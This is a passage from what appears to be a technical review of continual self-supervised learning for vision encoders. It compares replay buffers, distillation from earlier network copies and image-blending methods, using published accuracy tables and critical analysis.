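| Clustered memory and alignment to an EMA copy (full CLIMB) | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| FIFO buffer and alignment to an EMA copy | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| MinRed buffer and alignment to an EMA copy | 45.7% | 51.0% |
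| Reservoir buffer and alignment to an EMA copy | 44.8% | 48.6% |

The memory accounts for 28 of the 30 points gained. Over five runs, neither adding the alignment loss nor changing its reference to an EMA copy made a statistically significant difference on its own, but together they raised final accuracy significantly. CLIMB had significantly higher final accuracy than the other buffers, but its lead over FIFO and MinRed in the stream average was not significant.

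Much of the low score without memory may reflect a failure to learn, though Lefebvre and colleagues interpret it as catastrophic forgetting. If the network without memory trained on batches of ten images, each positive pair had only 18 negatives, all from the current stretch of the stream. Adding 128 stored images to each batch would raise the number of negatives to 274.

The FIFO result supports this reading. A task on this stream has about 5,700 images, so a buffer of the latest 2,500 can't replay anything older than the previous task. The network that used this buffer still finished within two points of CLIMB. The alignment loss may account for some of the retention, but the ablation doesn't include a FIFO buffer without that loss, which would show how much.

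CLIMB's lead over the simpler buffers may also depend on tuning. Lefebvre and colleagues chose its settings on this dataset and gave the other buffers the same learning rate and loss weight. CLIMB's final accuracy dropped to 51.1%, about the same as FIFO and MinRed, when they either lowered the limit from 30 to 20 images per cluster or allowed 150 short-term clusters instead of 100. Its accuracy also rose with memory size, from 47.4% with 1,000 images to 52.9% with 2,500, and then levelled off.

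The most varied buffer gave the lowest accuracy in a comparison by Lefebvre and colleagues. They estimated the effective number of distinct images in each buffer at the end of one run, using a measure that equals 1 if all the features are identical. It was 53 for reservoir sampling, 43 for CLIMB, 35 for MinRed and 29 for FIFO. They conclude that well-separated clusters matter more than variety. Reservoir sampling's low accuracy may also be due to heavy reuse, since it replays each stored image about ten times as often as FIFO does.

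### Why did minimum redundancy do badly in one test and well in another?

Yu and colleagues compared several selection rules within SCALE, on streams that presented classes one after another, for unequal lengths of time. The table gives final kNN accuracy. The k-means rule clusters the features and selects samples from the clusters.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 coarse classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 classes |
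|---|---|---|---|
| Selection using labels | 32.4% | 21.2% | 27.7% |
| Random selection | 29.8% | 20.1% | 23.7% |
| k-means clusters | 31.6% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| MinRed | 23.7% | 19.8% | 25.1% |
| Uniform subset selection | 32.2% | 23.2% | 31.3% |

MinRed scored six points below random selection on CIFAR-10. But in CLIMB's comparison of complete methods, MinRed reached 43.9% on Split CIFAR-100, statistically indistinguishable from CLIMB's 44.1%.

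The results conflict less on other datasets than on CIFAR-10. Even in the test by Yu and colleagues, MinRed was only 0.3 points behind random selection on CIFAR-100, and it was ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. They attribute MinRed's weaker results to the imbalance of the stream. In their view, MinRed favours unusual images without regard to the overall distribution, which biases the selection.

Lefebvre and colleagues varied the number of classes per task, and MinRed still did well on CIFAR-100. But each class had the same number of images, so their test doesn't show whether unequal class sizes are the problem.

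The two experiments also used the stored images differently. SCALE's contrastive loss uses them only as negatives, so the network never learns to match two views of a stored image. MinRed trains entirely on images from the buffer. A rule that selects good training images may not select good negatives. Testing both selection rules on the same imbalanced stream, first with stored images only as negatives and then as full training images, would show which difference matters.

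When Lefebvre and colleagues used MinRed's selection rule in CLIMB's training procedure, it matched FIFO and beat reservoir sampling. The selection rule alone therefore can't explain the complete MinRed method's weaker result of 43.3% on Split ImageNet-100.

### Short-term and long-term memory for video

For long video, *Memory Storyboard* (Yang and Ren, 2025) combines a short-term FIFO memory of 5,000 frames, covering roughly the last half hour, with a long-term reservoir of 45,000 frames sampled from everything before that. Yang and Ren trained networks from scratch on KrishnaCAM and on 221 hours of video from a camera worn by a young child. The two memories together hold 0.27% of the frames in the child's video.

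Memory Storyboard also divides recent video into segments averaging about three minutes, with boundaries placed so that frames within a segment are similar. It adds a contrastive loss that treats frames from the same segment as positives, which counters the tendency of ordinary contrastive training to push neighbouring frames apart. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after training on the child's video with 50,000 stored frames.

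| Memory | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Reservoir | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| MinRed | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| FIFO and reservoir | 24.9% | 20.2% |
| FIFO and reservoir, with segments | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| Shuffled training on all frames | 30.4% | 20.9% |

With SimCLR, having any long-term memory mattered far more than the rule for filling it, since the rules differed by only about a point. With SimSiam, MinRed and the combined memory both scored around five points higher than the plain reservoir. Using the segments then added nearly nine more points, which put the network well above shuffled training. That last gain came from a better training target rather than better storage, because the shuffled network had no segments to learn from.

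FIFO therefore did well on Split ImageNet-100, where photographs within a task arrive in random order, so the latest few thousand samples are varied. It failed on KrishnaCAM because the camera can stay in one place for hours, and a varied buffer then has to include older samples. Masip and colleagues note that CLA, an online method, also worked better with FIFO than with other buffers, but its benchmarks also consist of photographs.

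### Separate heads for present and past

Osiris, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes how the network uses stored images. When one projection head serves every loss, the attempt to preserve old features can interfere with learning new ones. Osiris attaches two heads to the same encoder. The first handles only a contrastive loss on current images. The second handles a loss that contrasts current images with stored ones, and another that preserves old knowledge:

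$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}+\tfrac12\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\right).$$

In Osiris-R, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ is a contrastive loss on stored images. In Osiris-D, it is a distillation loss computed against a copy of the encoder saved at the last task boundary. Both use a reservoir of 500 images.

Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs per task, so their results do not come from a single pass through the data. The table gives kNN accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks. The gain on new tasks is the average rise in a task's accuracy from just before to just after training on it.

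| Training | Final accuracy | Gain on new tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no buffer | 45.6% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary replay | 47.1% | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Osiris-R | 49.3% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Osiris-D | 50.1% | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Osiris-D with one shared head | 47.8% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Osiris-D without contrasting new and stored images | 45.9% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| All data together | 52.5% | | |

Ordinary replay improved final accuracy without reducing forgetting, so its benefit here came from better learning. In Osiris-D, removing the contrast between new and stored images lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and left the network barely better than one with no buffer. This fits the co-observation effect, since stored images help mainly by letting the network compare old images with new ones.

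Zhang and colleagues also found that some of the advantage of earlier methods came from correcting a fault in batch normalisation, whose running averages favour the latest task. When they replaced it with a layer that normalises each image separately, plain sequential training improved so much that existing methods, including the replay method LUMP, had a smaller advantage over it.

### Overfitting to the buffer

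Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks overfit to the stored images by comparing the contrastive loss on those images with the loss on all images from past tasks. With ordinary replay, LUMP and Osiris-R, the loss became clearly lower on the stored images, which suggests overfitting. The two losses stayed nearly equal with Osiris-D, probably because it does not train the network to tell stored images apart from each other.

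Osiris-R still beat ordinary replay and sequential training, so replay can help despite overfitting to the buffer. But overfitting limits how much a small buffer can contribute. One way to reduce overfitting is to use stored images only as negatives, as SCALE does. Masip and colleagues describe another method, which adds noise to the reference network's outputs for replayed images.

Yang and Ren instead varied the mix of old and recent frames in each batch. They kept the short-term memory at 5,000 frames, varied the long-term memory from 5,000 to 100,000, and drew between 12.5% and 75% of each batch from the short-term memory. For a fixed number of updates, a small long-term memory worked best when most of the batch was recent, and a large one worked best when about half was. For a fixed amount of video, a large long-term memory worked best with batches made up mostly of old frames. Such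 batches use up new video more slowly, so the network gets more updates from the same recording.

### The cost of keeping images

All of these methods store raw images or patches, because stored features go out of date as the encoder changes. A buffer of 2,500 CIFAR images takes up less than 8 megabytes. At the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, 2,500 uncompressed images take up about 376 megabytes, eight times the size of the weights of the ResNet-18 encoder that CLIMB trains. The 50,000 frames of the video experiments would take up 7.5 gigabytes at that resolution, although ordinary compression would reduce this considerably.

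Selecting which samples to keep also takes time. CLIMB took nearly three hours longer on Split ImageNet-100 than a similar method with a FIFO buffer, and SCALE took three to four times as long as CLIMB, probably because of its memory update.

Privacy can be a stricter limit than storage space. A camera worn at home records family members and visitors, and a long-term memory may hold their pictures for months. Cutting the images into patches does not solve this, because a single patch can show a face. Taylor and colleagues suggest storing only features and using a decoder to rebuild the patches from them. Lefebvre and colleagues propose compressed representations or a generative model, but point out that either would have to work with an encoder that keeps changing.

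## Does distillation preserve old knowledge when no one marks the boundaries?

A learner that cannot keep old images can keep an old copy of its network instead. Most of these experiments use a ResNet-18 encoder, and a copy of it takes up less than 50 megabytes and contains no images. In distillation, this copy acts as a teacher, and the current network trains to preserve what the copy computes for each image. The designer has to decide what the network should preserve and, if the stream has no task boundaries, when to make the copy.

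### Keeping old features recoverable

The simplest distillation loss is the squared distance between the new and old features, $\|f(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\|^2$. But it penalises new features as well as lost ones. Suppose the old encoder outputs $(c,0)$, where $c$ measures colour, and a later task requires shape, $s$. Let $c$ and $s$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

A more lenient loss adds a small network $m$, called a predictor or projector, which learns to compute the old features from the new ones. The loss becomes $\|m(f(x))-f_{\text{old}}(x)\|^2$, so the old features only have to be recoverable from the new ones. The table gives each loss averaged over many images, using the best possible predictor.

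| New features | What has changed | Direct matching | With a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(c,0)$ | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $(c,s)$ | shape added | 1 | 0 |
| $(s,c)$ | shape added, colour moved | 3 | 0 |
| $(s,s)$ | shape added, colour lost | 3 | 1 |

Direct matching penalises moving the colour feature as much as losing it. The predictor can adjust to the move, much as a refitted probe does, so it penalises only losing the feature.

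This protection has limits. Most of these methods compare the networks only on current images. If those images show lorries, features that distinguish cat breeds may hardly vary, so the loss does little to protect them. The predictor is also usually nonlinear, so it may recover information that a linear probe cannot use.

### CaSSLe: one frozen copy per task

Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*, introduced CaSSLe. The copy that it freezes at each task boundary includes the projection head. Let $z^A$ and $z^B$ be the current network's outputs for two views of an image, and let $\bar z^A$ be the frozen copy's output for the first view. With a predictor $g$, the loss is

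$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}(z^A,z^B)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}(g(z^A),\bar z^A).$$

Both terms use the same self-supervised loss, with equal weight. With SimCLR, for example, the second term trains the network to pick out the copy's output for the same image from its outputs for other images. Using the same loss twice avoids conflicts between different ways of normalising the features.

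Fini and colleagues trained for 500 epochs on each of five CIFAR-100 tasks. The table gives final linear-probe accuracy.

| Training | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no protection | 48.9% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| CaSSLe without the predictor | 52.6% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| CaSSLe | 58.3% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| All data together | 65.8% | 70.9% | 70.5% |

The predictor accounts for more than half of the gain with SimCLR and about half with Barlow Twins. Less forgetting explains little of SimCLR's 9.4-point gain, because measured forgetting fell only from 1.0 to 0.2 points. Sequential training was probably replacing old features with new ones that were about as useful for the old classes, so accuracy on those classes hardly dropped, but the features did not accumulate. Forgetting was a larger part of the problem on ImageNet-100, where CaSSLe with Barlow Twins cut it from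 10.7 to 1.3 points and raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.2%.

In another test on ImageNet-100, a SimCLR network trained on five groups of classes in turn, with no protection against forgetting, scored 61.5%. A network that spent the whole training time on only one fifth of the classes scored 63.1%. CaSSLe raised the sequential network's score to 68.0%, still well short of the 77.5% from training on all the data together. This gap is consistent with Hess and colleagues' finding that distillation does not restore co-observation.

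CaSSLe adds about 30% to training time and memory, and it can be redundant. When each task contained a random mixture of classes, it lowered BYOL's accuracy from 74.0% to 73.3%. Fini and colleagues think this is because retaining old knowledge matters less on such a sequence, and because BYOL already trains towards an EMA copy of itself, which carries some information about the past.

### PFR and POCON: other ways to use a frozen copy

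*Continually Learning Self-Supervised Representations with Projected Functional Regularization* (Gomez-Villa, Twardowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method, PFR. It also uses a frozen copy and a predictor, but it compares their outputs by cosine similarity and gives the distillation term an adjustable weight. The table gives final accuracy after four tasks.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
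|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no protection | 54.8% | 39.1% |
| Direct matching of features | 57.8% | 36.6% |
| PFR | 59.7% | 42.3% |
| All data together | 65.4% | 46.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, direct matching was worse than no protection. On CIFAR-100, it also preserved the old features less well than PFR did. After the last task, the CKA similarity to the features learned on the first task was 0.72 with direct matching and 0.82 with PFR.

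In CaSSLe and PFR, the same weights have to learn new material and preserve old material at the same time. POCON, which Gomez-Villa, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Plasticity-Optimized Complementary Networks for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, divides the work between two networks:

1. An expert network $g$ trains on the current task with no protection against forgetting.
2. The main network $f$ then trains to keep two sets of features recoverable, those of the expert and those of its own earlier copy. With predictors $n$ and $m$, the loss for each image is $\|n(f(x))-g(x)\|+\|m(f(x))-f_{\text{old}}(x)\|$. (The printed formula applies $n$ to the expert's output, which doesn't match the description in the text.)
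3. The main network's weights are the starting point for the next expert.

The advantage grows as the tasks become smaller and more numerous, as the final accuracies show.

| Training | CIFAR-100, 4 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | CIFAR-100, 100 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | ImageNet-100, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 54.8% | 45.0% | 27.0% | 56.1% | 21.0% |
| CaSSLe | 59.8% | 49.6% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
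| PFR | 59.7% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 66.1% | 38.3% |
| POCON | 63.7% | 56.8% | 48.9% | 66.3% | 45.4% |

With four tasks on Tiny-ImageNet, however, POCON scored 41.0%, slightly below the 42.0% without protection. It also trains for much longer, with 250 epochs for the expert and 500 for the main network on each CIFAR-100 task.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also tested a version of POCON without boundaries, on a CIFAR-100 sequence in which one task blended gradually into the next. This version copies the expert after a fixed number of steps, then distils the copy into the main network while the expert keeps learning. Both processes use only the current batch. The method improved steadily and soon overtook a similarly adapted PFR. But they warn that both the expert and the transfer of its knowledge get worse when each task has too few samples, as happens when the setting approaches online learning.

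### How old should the teacher be?

Without boundaries, a method needs another way to decide how old a copy of the network to use as its teacher. Suppose each update moves the weights a distance $v$ in the same direction. A copy made one update ago is only $v$ away, so its outputs are almost identical to the network's and the distillation loss hardly pulls the network back. Because this teacher is replaced after every update, the network can still drift without limit. After $n$ updates, a copy from the start of the stream is $nv$ away and pulls strongly, but towards a network that had learned almost nothing.

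An EMA copy is a compromise. After each update of the trained weights $\theta$, the copy's weights $\theta'$ change according to

$$\theta'\leftarrow\beta\theta'+(1-\beta)\theta.$$

With the usual $\beta=0.999$, any past state's share of the copy halves every $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.999\approx 693$ updates. If the weights drift by a steady $v$ per update, the copy settles $\beta v/(1-\beta)=999v$ behind them, as far back as a copy made 999 updates ago.

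The training budgets in the CLA experiments of Cignoni and colleagues imply 675 updates for each of the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks. A state from the start of a task would therefore make up 51% of the copy after one task, 26% after two and 3% after five. An ImageNet-100 task lasts about 1,725 updates, so the share falls to 18% after one task.

Old features can survive after the old weights are gone, though. If the teacher still represents something from an earlier task, a network that keeps the teacher's features recoverable also retains it, and so does the next version of the teacher. But each transfer can lose a little, and the method never compares the result with the original features.

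### SCALE: preserving similarities between images

SCALE, the online method of Yu and colleagues, uses the network from the previous batch as its teacher. It preserves the similarities between images, not the features themselves. For views $i$ and $j$ in a batch, with feature vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, it computes

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\kappa)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\kappa)},\qquad p_{ij}=\tfrac12\,(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}),$$

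where $\kappa$ is a temperature. The forgetting loss measures how far these values have moved from those of the previous network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ij}^{\text{past}}}.$$

(The printed version has a minus sign, which contradicts the description because it would reward change.) The batch also contains stored images, so the loss covers similarities between old and new images.

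This method needs no predictor, because rotating the whole feature space leaves every similarity unchanged. But it restricts new learning more than a predictor does. If the old network encodes only colour, it gives a red car and a red apple similar features. Learning shape would separate them, and the loss penalises that separation even though colour can still be recovered from the new features.

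In an ablation on streams that presented classes one after another, adding the forgetting loss raised SCALE's kNN accuracy from 30.45% to 32.18% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.40% to 31.33% on Tiny-ImageNet. The choice of contrastive loss mattered far more. SCALE's contrastive loss also treats sufficiently similar images in a batch as positives, and without any forgetting loss it scored 11.6 points higher than SimCLR's loss on CIFAR-10.

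The small effect is expected because the teacher is so recent. It slows each step but has no record of the network's state a thousand steps earlier. Increasing the weight of the loss doesn't solve this. A weight of 0.1 worked best on most CIFAR-10 streams, and larger weights could stop the network from learning useful features.

### CLA: aligning only the replayed images

CLA (Continual Latent Alignment) adapts CaSSLe and PFR to a stream without boundaries. It keeps the predictor, here called $a$, and measures agreement by cosine similarity, but takes its targets from a continuously changing source. There are three versions:

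- CLA-b stores no images and compares the network with an EMA copy on the current batch.
- CLA-E adds a FIFO buffer and compares the network with an EMA copy on replayed images only.
- CLA-R stores each image's features along with the image and uses those features as the target. Each time it replays an image, it replaces the stored features with the average of the stored and current ones.

For CLA-E and CLA-R, let $z_{r1}$ and $z_{r2}$ be the outputs for two views of a replayed image, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ their targets, which are identical in CLA-R. The total loss is

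$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}-\frac{\omega}{2}\left[\cos(a(z_{r1}),t_1)+\cos(a(z_{r2}),t_2)\right].$$

The self-supervised term uses both new and replayed images. The alignment term leaves out the new images, which gives the network more freedom to learn from them.

Cignoni and colleagues compared methods under the same backward-pass budget, using SimSiam and a buffer of 2,000 images. Each step combined ten new images with 128 stored ones, except for MinRed, which trained only on stored images. CaSSLe required the task boundaries as input. The network trained on shuffled data made many passes through the data within the same budget.

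| Training | CIFAR-100, final | CIFAR-100, stream average | ImageNet-100, final | ImageNet-100, stream average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO replay | 40.5% | 32.1% | 38.0% | 31.3% |
| Reservoir replay | 41.5% | 32.7% | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| MinRed | 41.8% | 34.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| CaSSLe with replay and known boundaries | 40.8% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| CLA-E | 43.1% | 36.0% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| CLA-R | 42.9% | 39.0% | 43.2% | 40.5% |
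| Shuffled data | 39.9% | | 40.9% | |

Comparing CLA-E with FIFO replay is the cleanest test of alignment, because both use the same kind of buffer. With SimSiam, alignment added 2.6 points to final accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on ImageNet-100. But the gain depends on the setting. With SimCLR, it was only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, though still 7 on ImageNet-100. In CLIMB, the alignment loss added only about two points to final accuracy.

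CLA-b uses alignment without stored images. On a budget about one fourteenth as large, it raised final accuracy from 21.2% to 23.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 21.4% to 24.6% on ImageNet-100. CaSSLe with known boundaries reached 24.2% and 27.2%, so a fixed copy of the network saved at a boundary can still be the better teacher.

### Does CLA remember better or learn faster?

Cignoni and colleagues credit alignment with preventing forgetting and speeding up learning, but several of their results point more to faster learning. CLA-R had the best average over the stream, even though its targets are very recent. Each step uses 128 of 2,000 stored images, so an image comes up about every 16 steps, and each time its old target loses half its weight. Changing $\beta$ also made little difference to CLA-E, though it should matter to a method that relies on long memory.

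The results with different buffers also support this reading. At ten images per batch, the FIFO buffer covers only the latest 200 batches, less than one task. With a reservoir buffer, which does contain old images, CLA-E's final accuracy fell to 40.1% on CIFAR-100 and 34.4% on ImageNet-100, both lower than reservoir replay without alignment. Alignment on repeatedly replayed old images may constrain the network too much.

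Cignoni and colleagues also tested CLA as a first stage before ordinary training. They trained networks on the stream with CLA, then continued training them on shuffled data. With SimSiam, these networks did better than networks trained only on shuffled data with the same total training budget. With SimCLR, they did better on ImageNet-100, but the two approaches performed about equally well on CIFAR-100.

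The result is surprising because researchers usually treat shuffled training as an upper bound. Cignoni and colleagues suggest that it comes from repeated training on the buffered images and the faster adaptation that alignment allows. Replay evidently contributes, since reservoir replay without alignment also beat shuffled training on CIFAR-100. Adding the alignment loss to shuffled training would show whether the stream itself contributes too.

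The head start is also limited to early training. When the network took six steps per batch instead of three, shuffled training overtook every method on the stream. With more computation, accuracy kept rising under shuffled training but levelled off on the stream.

Masip and colleagues conclude in their survey that CLA scales poorly with compute, mainly helps early in pretraining, and acts more as a regulariser than as a complete solution to continual learning. A regulariser is a term that steadies training by restricting what the network can do. In the SimSiam comparison above, CLA worked best with learning rates about three times as high as those for plain replay, which Cignoni and colleagues attribute to the regularising effect of alignment.

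CLA does scale poorly compared with shuffled training, but the other replay methods also levelled off, so the small supply of stored images is a likelier cause than alignment. How much CLA retains is also hard to judge, because final and average accuracy combine retention with new learning. Measuring relative forgetting would separate the two.

### EVOLVE: teachers from outside the stream

Distilling from a past copy of the network can only preserve what the network has already learned from the stream, so it does little against catastrophic non-learning, where the network fails to learn useful features in the first place. In *EVOLVE*, Yu, Rosing and Guo tested five self-supervised methods on video from Stream-51. Even with a replay buffer, all five ended with lower kNN accuracy than an untrained network.

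EVOLVE therefore uses four frozen networks, or experts, trained beforehand on ImageNet. Two learned with labels and two without. For a batch of $n$ images, each expert produces an $n\times n$ table $K_e$ of similarities between the images, and the learner produces its own table $L$. The method compares the two with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K_e,L)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_eHL H)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

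The matrix $H$ subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace adds up the products of matching entries. The score is high when the same pairs of images are unusually similar in both the expert's features and the learner's. Since both tables are $n\times n$, the networks can have different architectures and numbers of features. Training adds the term $-\sum_e p_e\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K_e,L)$ to the self-supervised loss, where $p_e$ is the weight of expert $e$.

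EVOLVE weights each expert by its confidence, which is the probability that the expert's features assign to the correct match between two views of an image, as in SimCLR's loss. After each batch, each expert's weight moves 5% of the way towards its latest confidence, and the method rescales the weights to add up to 1. An old confidence score loses half its influence in about 14 batches, so the balance can shift quickly when the scene changes. On Stream-51 with BYOL, this rule gave 30.2% kNN accuracy, compared with 21.5% for equal weights, but on two other datasets it was within three points of every alternative.

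However, a confident expert isn't necessarily relevant. It can match two crops of one photograph by texture or colour and still miss the distinction that matters on the stream.

The experts add information because they were trained on a large, varied and shuffled collection. They provide a signal about which images belong together even when the current scene offers few clues, so they can counter non-learning as well as forgetting. Like any frozen network, they never drift, but they also cannot transfer distinctions that are missing from their own features.

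The experts' help also makes the comparison with other methods less even. Two of the experts learned from labels, and all four trained on ImageNet data that includes Tiny-ImageNet, one of the test datasets. A fair comparison should therefore include the experts. Yu and colleagues report that EVOLVE can match or surpass the best expert if the training stream is long enough, for example with several epochs. The practical benefit would then be a much smaller network that can run on a local device.

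During training, however, the device must send images to a server that runs the experts. A batch of 128 CIFAR-sized images requires exchanging about 720 kilobytes. At 224 by 224 pixels, the uncompressed images alone would take 19 megabytes. Yu and colleagues propose encryption to protect privacy but leave it to future work.

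## Does interpolating inputs or weights help?

Input interpolation blends a stored image with a new one, and weight interpolation averages the weights of an earlier network with those of a later one. Both combine old and new into one, whereas replay trains a network on old and new images side by side and distillation compares an old network with a new one. The two kinds of interpolation use the same formula but work differently, and the evidence for them comes from separate experiments.

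### Blending a new image with a stored one

LUMP (Lifelong Unsupervised Mixup), the method of Madaan and colleagues, replaces each new image with a weighted average of that image and a randomly chosen stored one:

$$\tilde x=\lambda\,x_{\text{new}}+(1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose two pixels have brightness values of 200 and 60 in the new image, and 40 and 180 in the stored one. With $\lambda=0.75$, the blended values are $0.75\times200+0.25\times40=160$ and $0.75\times60+0.25\times180=90$. The blended image looks like a double exposure. The network then trains on two altered views of it with an ordinary self-supervised loss, such as SimSiam's.

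The random weight $\lambda$ follows a Beta distribution with density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, most values fall near 0 or 1, so one image dominates most blends.

| $\alpha$ | Share of blends that are at least 90% one image |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 48% |
| 1 (all weights equally likely) | 20% |

Madaan and colleagues list a setting of 0.1 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.4 for Tiny-ImageNet, presumably for $\alpha$. If so, LUMP on CIFAR is close to ordinary replay in which half the images are old, except that most images have a faint second image on top.

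"Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning" argues that LUMP's blending of old and new images encourages the network to behave linearly across tasks, so that its features change gradually between old and new data. Supervised mixup, the technique LUMP adapts, achieves this by blending the labels in the same proportion as the images. LUMP has no labels, and its loss compares a blend only with another view of the same blend. The blend's features therefore don't have to lie between those of the two original images, so any smoothing must be indirect.

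In the original experiments, networks trained for 200 epochs per task, with buffers of 200 to 256 images. The table gives final kNN accuracy using SimSiam, with forgetting in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90.1% (5.4) | 75.4% (10.2) | 71.1% (9.5) |
| SI | 92.8% (1.8) | 80.1% (5.5) | 72.3% (8.3) |
| DER | 91.2% (4.6) | 77.3% (9.3) | 71.9% (8.4) |
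| LUMP | 91.0% (2.9) | 82.3% (4.7) | 76.7% (3.5) |
| All data together | 95.8% | 86.3% | 82.9% |

LUMP did best on the two harder datasets and cut forgetting there by more than half. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than SI, which stores no images and penalises changes to important weights.

The table can't separate the effect of blending from that of replay, because no method in it simply trained on stored images without blending them. DER also stores images, but uses them only to keep their features from changing. The test was also lenient. The classifier chose only among the two or five classes of a single task, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network could tell old classes from new ones.

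### Outside tests of LUMP

Other researchers have found smaller gains. Fini and colleagues tested LUMP on five CIFAR-100 tasks with a probe that chose among all 100 classes. LUMP scored 3.4 to 3.7 points higher than training with no protection against forgetting, depending on the self-supervised loss (scores reprinted in *CroMo-Mixup*, Mushtaq, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2024). CaSSLe gained clearly more in the same experiments without storing any images.

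Möllenbrok, Rasti and Demir (2025), in *Continual Self-Supervised Learning with Masked Autoencoders in Remote Sensing*, trained networks on four sets of aerial and satellite images in turn. They measured mean average precision, a score for images with several labels, on a separate set of aerial photographs. LUMP, which adds blending to replay, did not improve on ordinary replay in this test: it ended at 62.4%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary replay and 61.1% for training without protection against forgetting.

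### Blends as extra views of an image

*Domain-Aware Augmentations for Unsupervised Online General Continual Learning* (Michel, Negrel and colleagues, 2023) applied blending to single-pass streams. Each batch combined ten new images with up to 200 stored ones.

Their method treats a blend differently from LUMP. LUMP makes it an entirely new image, whereas Michel and colleagues make it another view of the image that supplies at least half of its content. The network therefore learns to recognise an image even when part of another is mixed in. They create three kinds of views, each using a second image from the stream:

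- Mixup averages the two images, with a weight between 0.5 and 1 on the first.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from the second image over at most half of the first.
- Style transfer gives the first image the colours and textures of the second.

Ordinary cropping and recolouring produce a limited range of variations, so a network that replays a stored image many times can overfit to them. Interpolation can combine the stored image with new images, which the stream keeps supplying.

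The table gives final accuracy. The classifier assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average, which was calculated from labelled versions of the images left in memory.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 stored | CIFAR-100, 5,000 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 10,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMP | 25.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| SimCLR with replay | 48.8% | 23.6% | 18.0% |
| Seven ordinary views | 52.9% | 31.3% | 20.2% |
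| Four ordinary and three domain-aware views | 56.0% | 33.2% | 22.1% |

Replacing three ordinary views with domain-aware ones added two to three points. On CIFAR-100, most of the total gain came from using more views. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of blending from that of style transfer, which brings in outside knowledge through a network pretrained on another image collection.

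With seven views plus the original, each step processes eight versions of each image, four times as many as the SimCLR baseline's two. This still seems a good use of computation. With 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, one step with seven ordinary views gave 27.3%, while four steps with one view each, which process the same number of images, gave 23.8%.

LUMP's very low scores are harder to interpret. Michel and colleagues adapted it to the stream and say only that their version used "the unsupervised contrastive loss". If they kept SimSiam from the original method, that could explain the low scores, because SimSiam with ordinary replay and the same memory scored only 7.5% on CIFAR-100.

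### Training the network to recognise both parts of a blend

CroMo-Mixup addresses what Mushtaq and colleagues call task confusion, where a network can tell classes apart within a task but not across tasks. They first showed that this confusion can occur without forgetting. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes, took each batch from a single group, and moved to the next group after every training step. Each group returned so often that the network had little time to forget it.

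Even so, four self-supervised methods scored at least four points lower on the training images than they did with fully mixed batches. Most of the extra errors were confusions between groups, and supervised training showed no such drop. This resembles catastrophic non-learning, since the network never had to separate two groups within one batch.

CroMo-Mixup therefore compares each blend with both of its original images, in the same proportion as the blend:

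$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}(z_{\text{mix}},z_{\text{new}})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}(z_{\text{mix}},\bar z_{\text{old}}).$$

The current network produces $z_{\text{mix}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$, while a copy frozen at the last task boundary produces $\bar z_{\text{old}}$. This links a blend to its originals, which LUMP does not do. The full method also trains on the new images alone and adds CaSSLe's distillation. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after five CIFAR-100 tasks.

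| Training | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 57.2% | 47.8% | 56.1% |
| CaSSLe with stored images | 61.3% | 59.5% | 57.4% |
| CroMo-Mixup without distillation | 63.9% | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| CroMo-Mixup | 65.5% | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| All data together | 70.0% | 65.1% | 66.7% |

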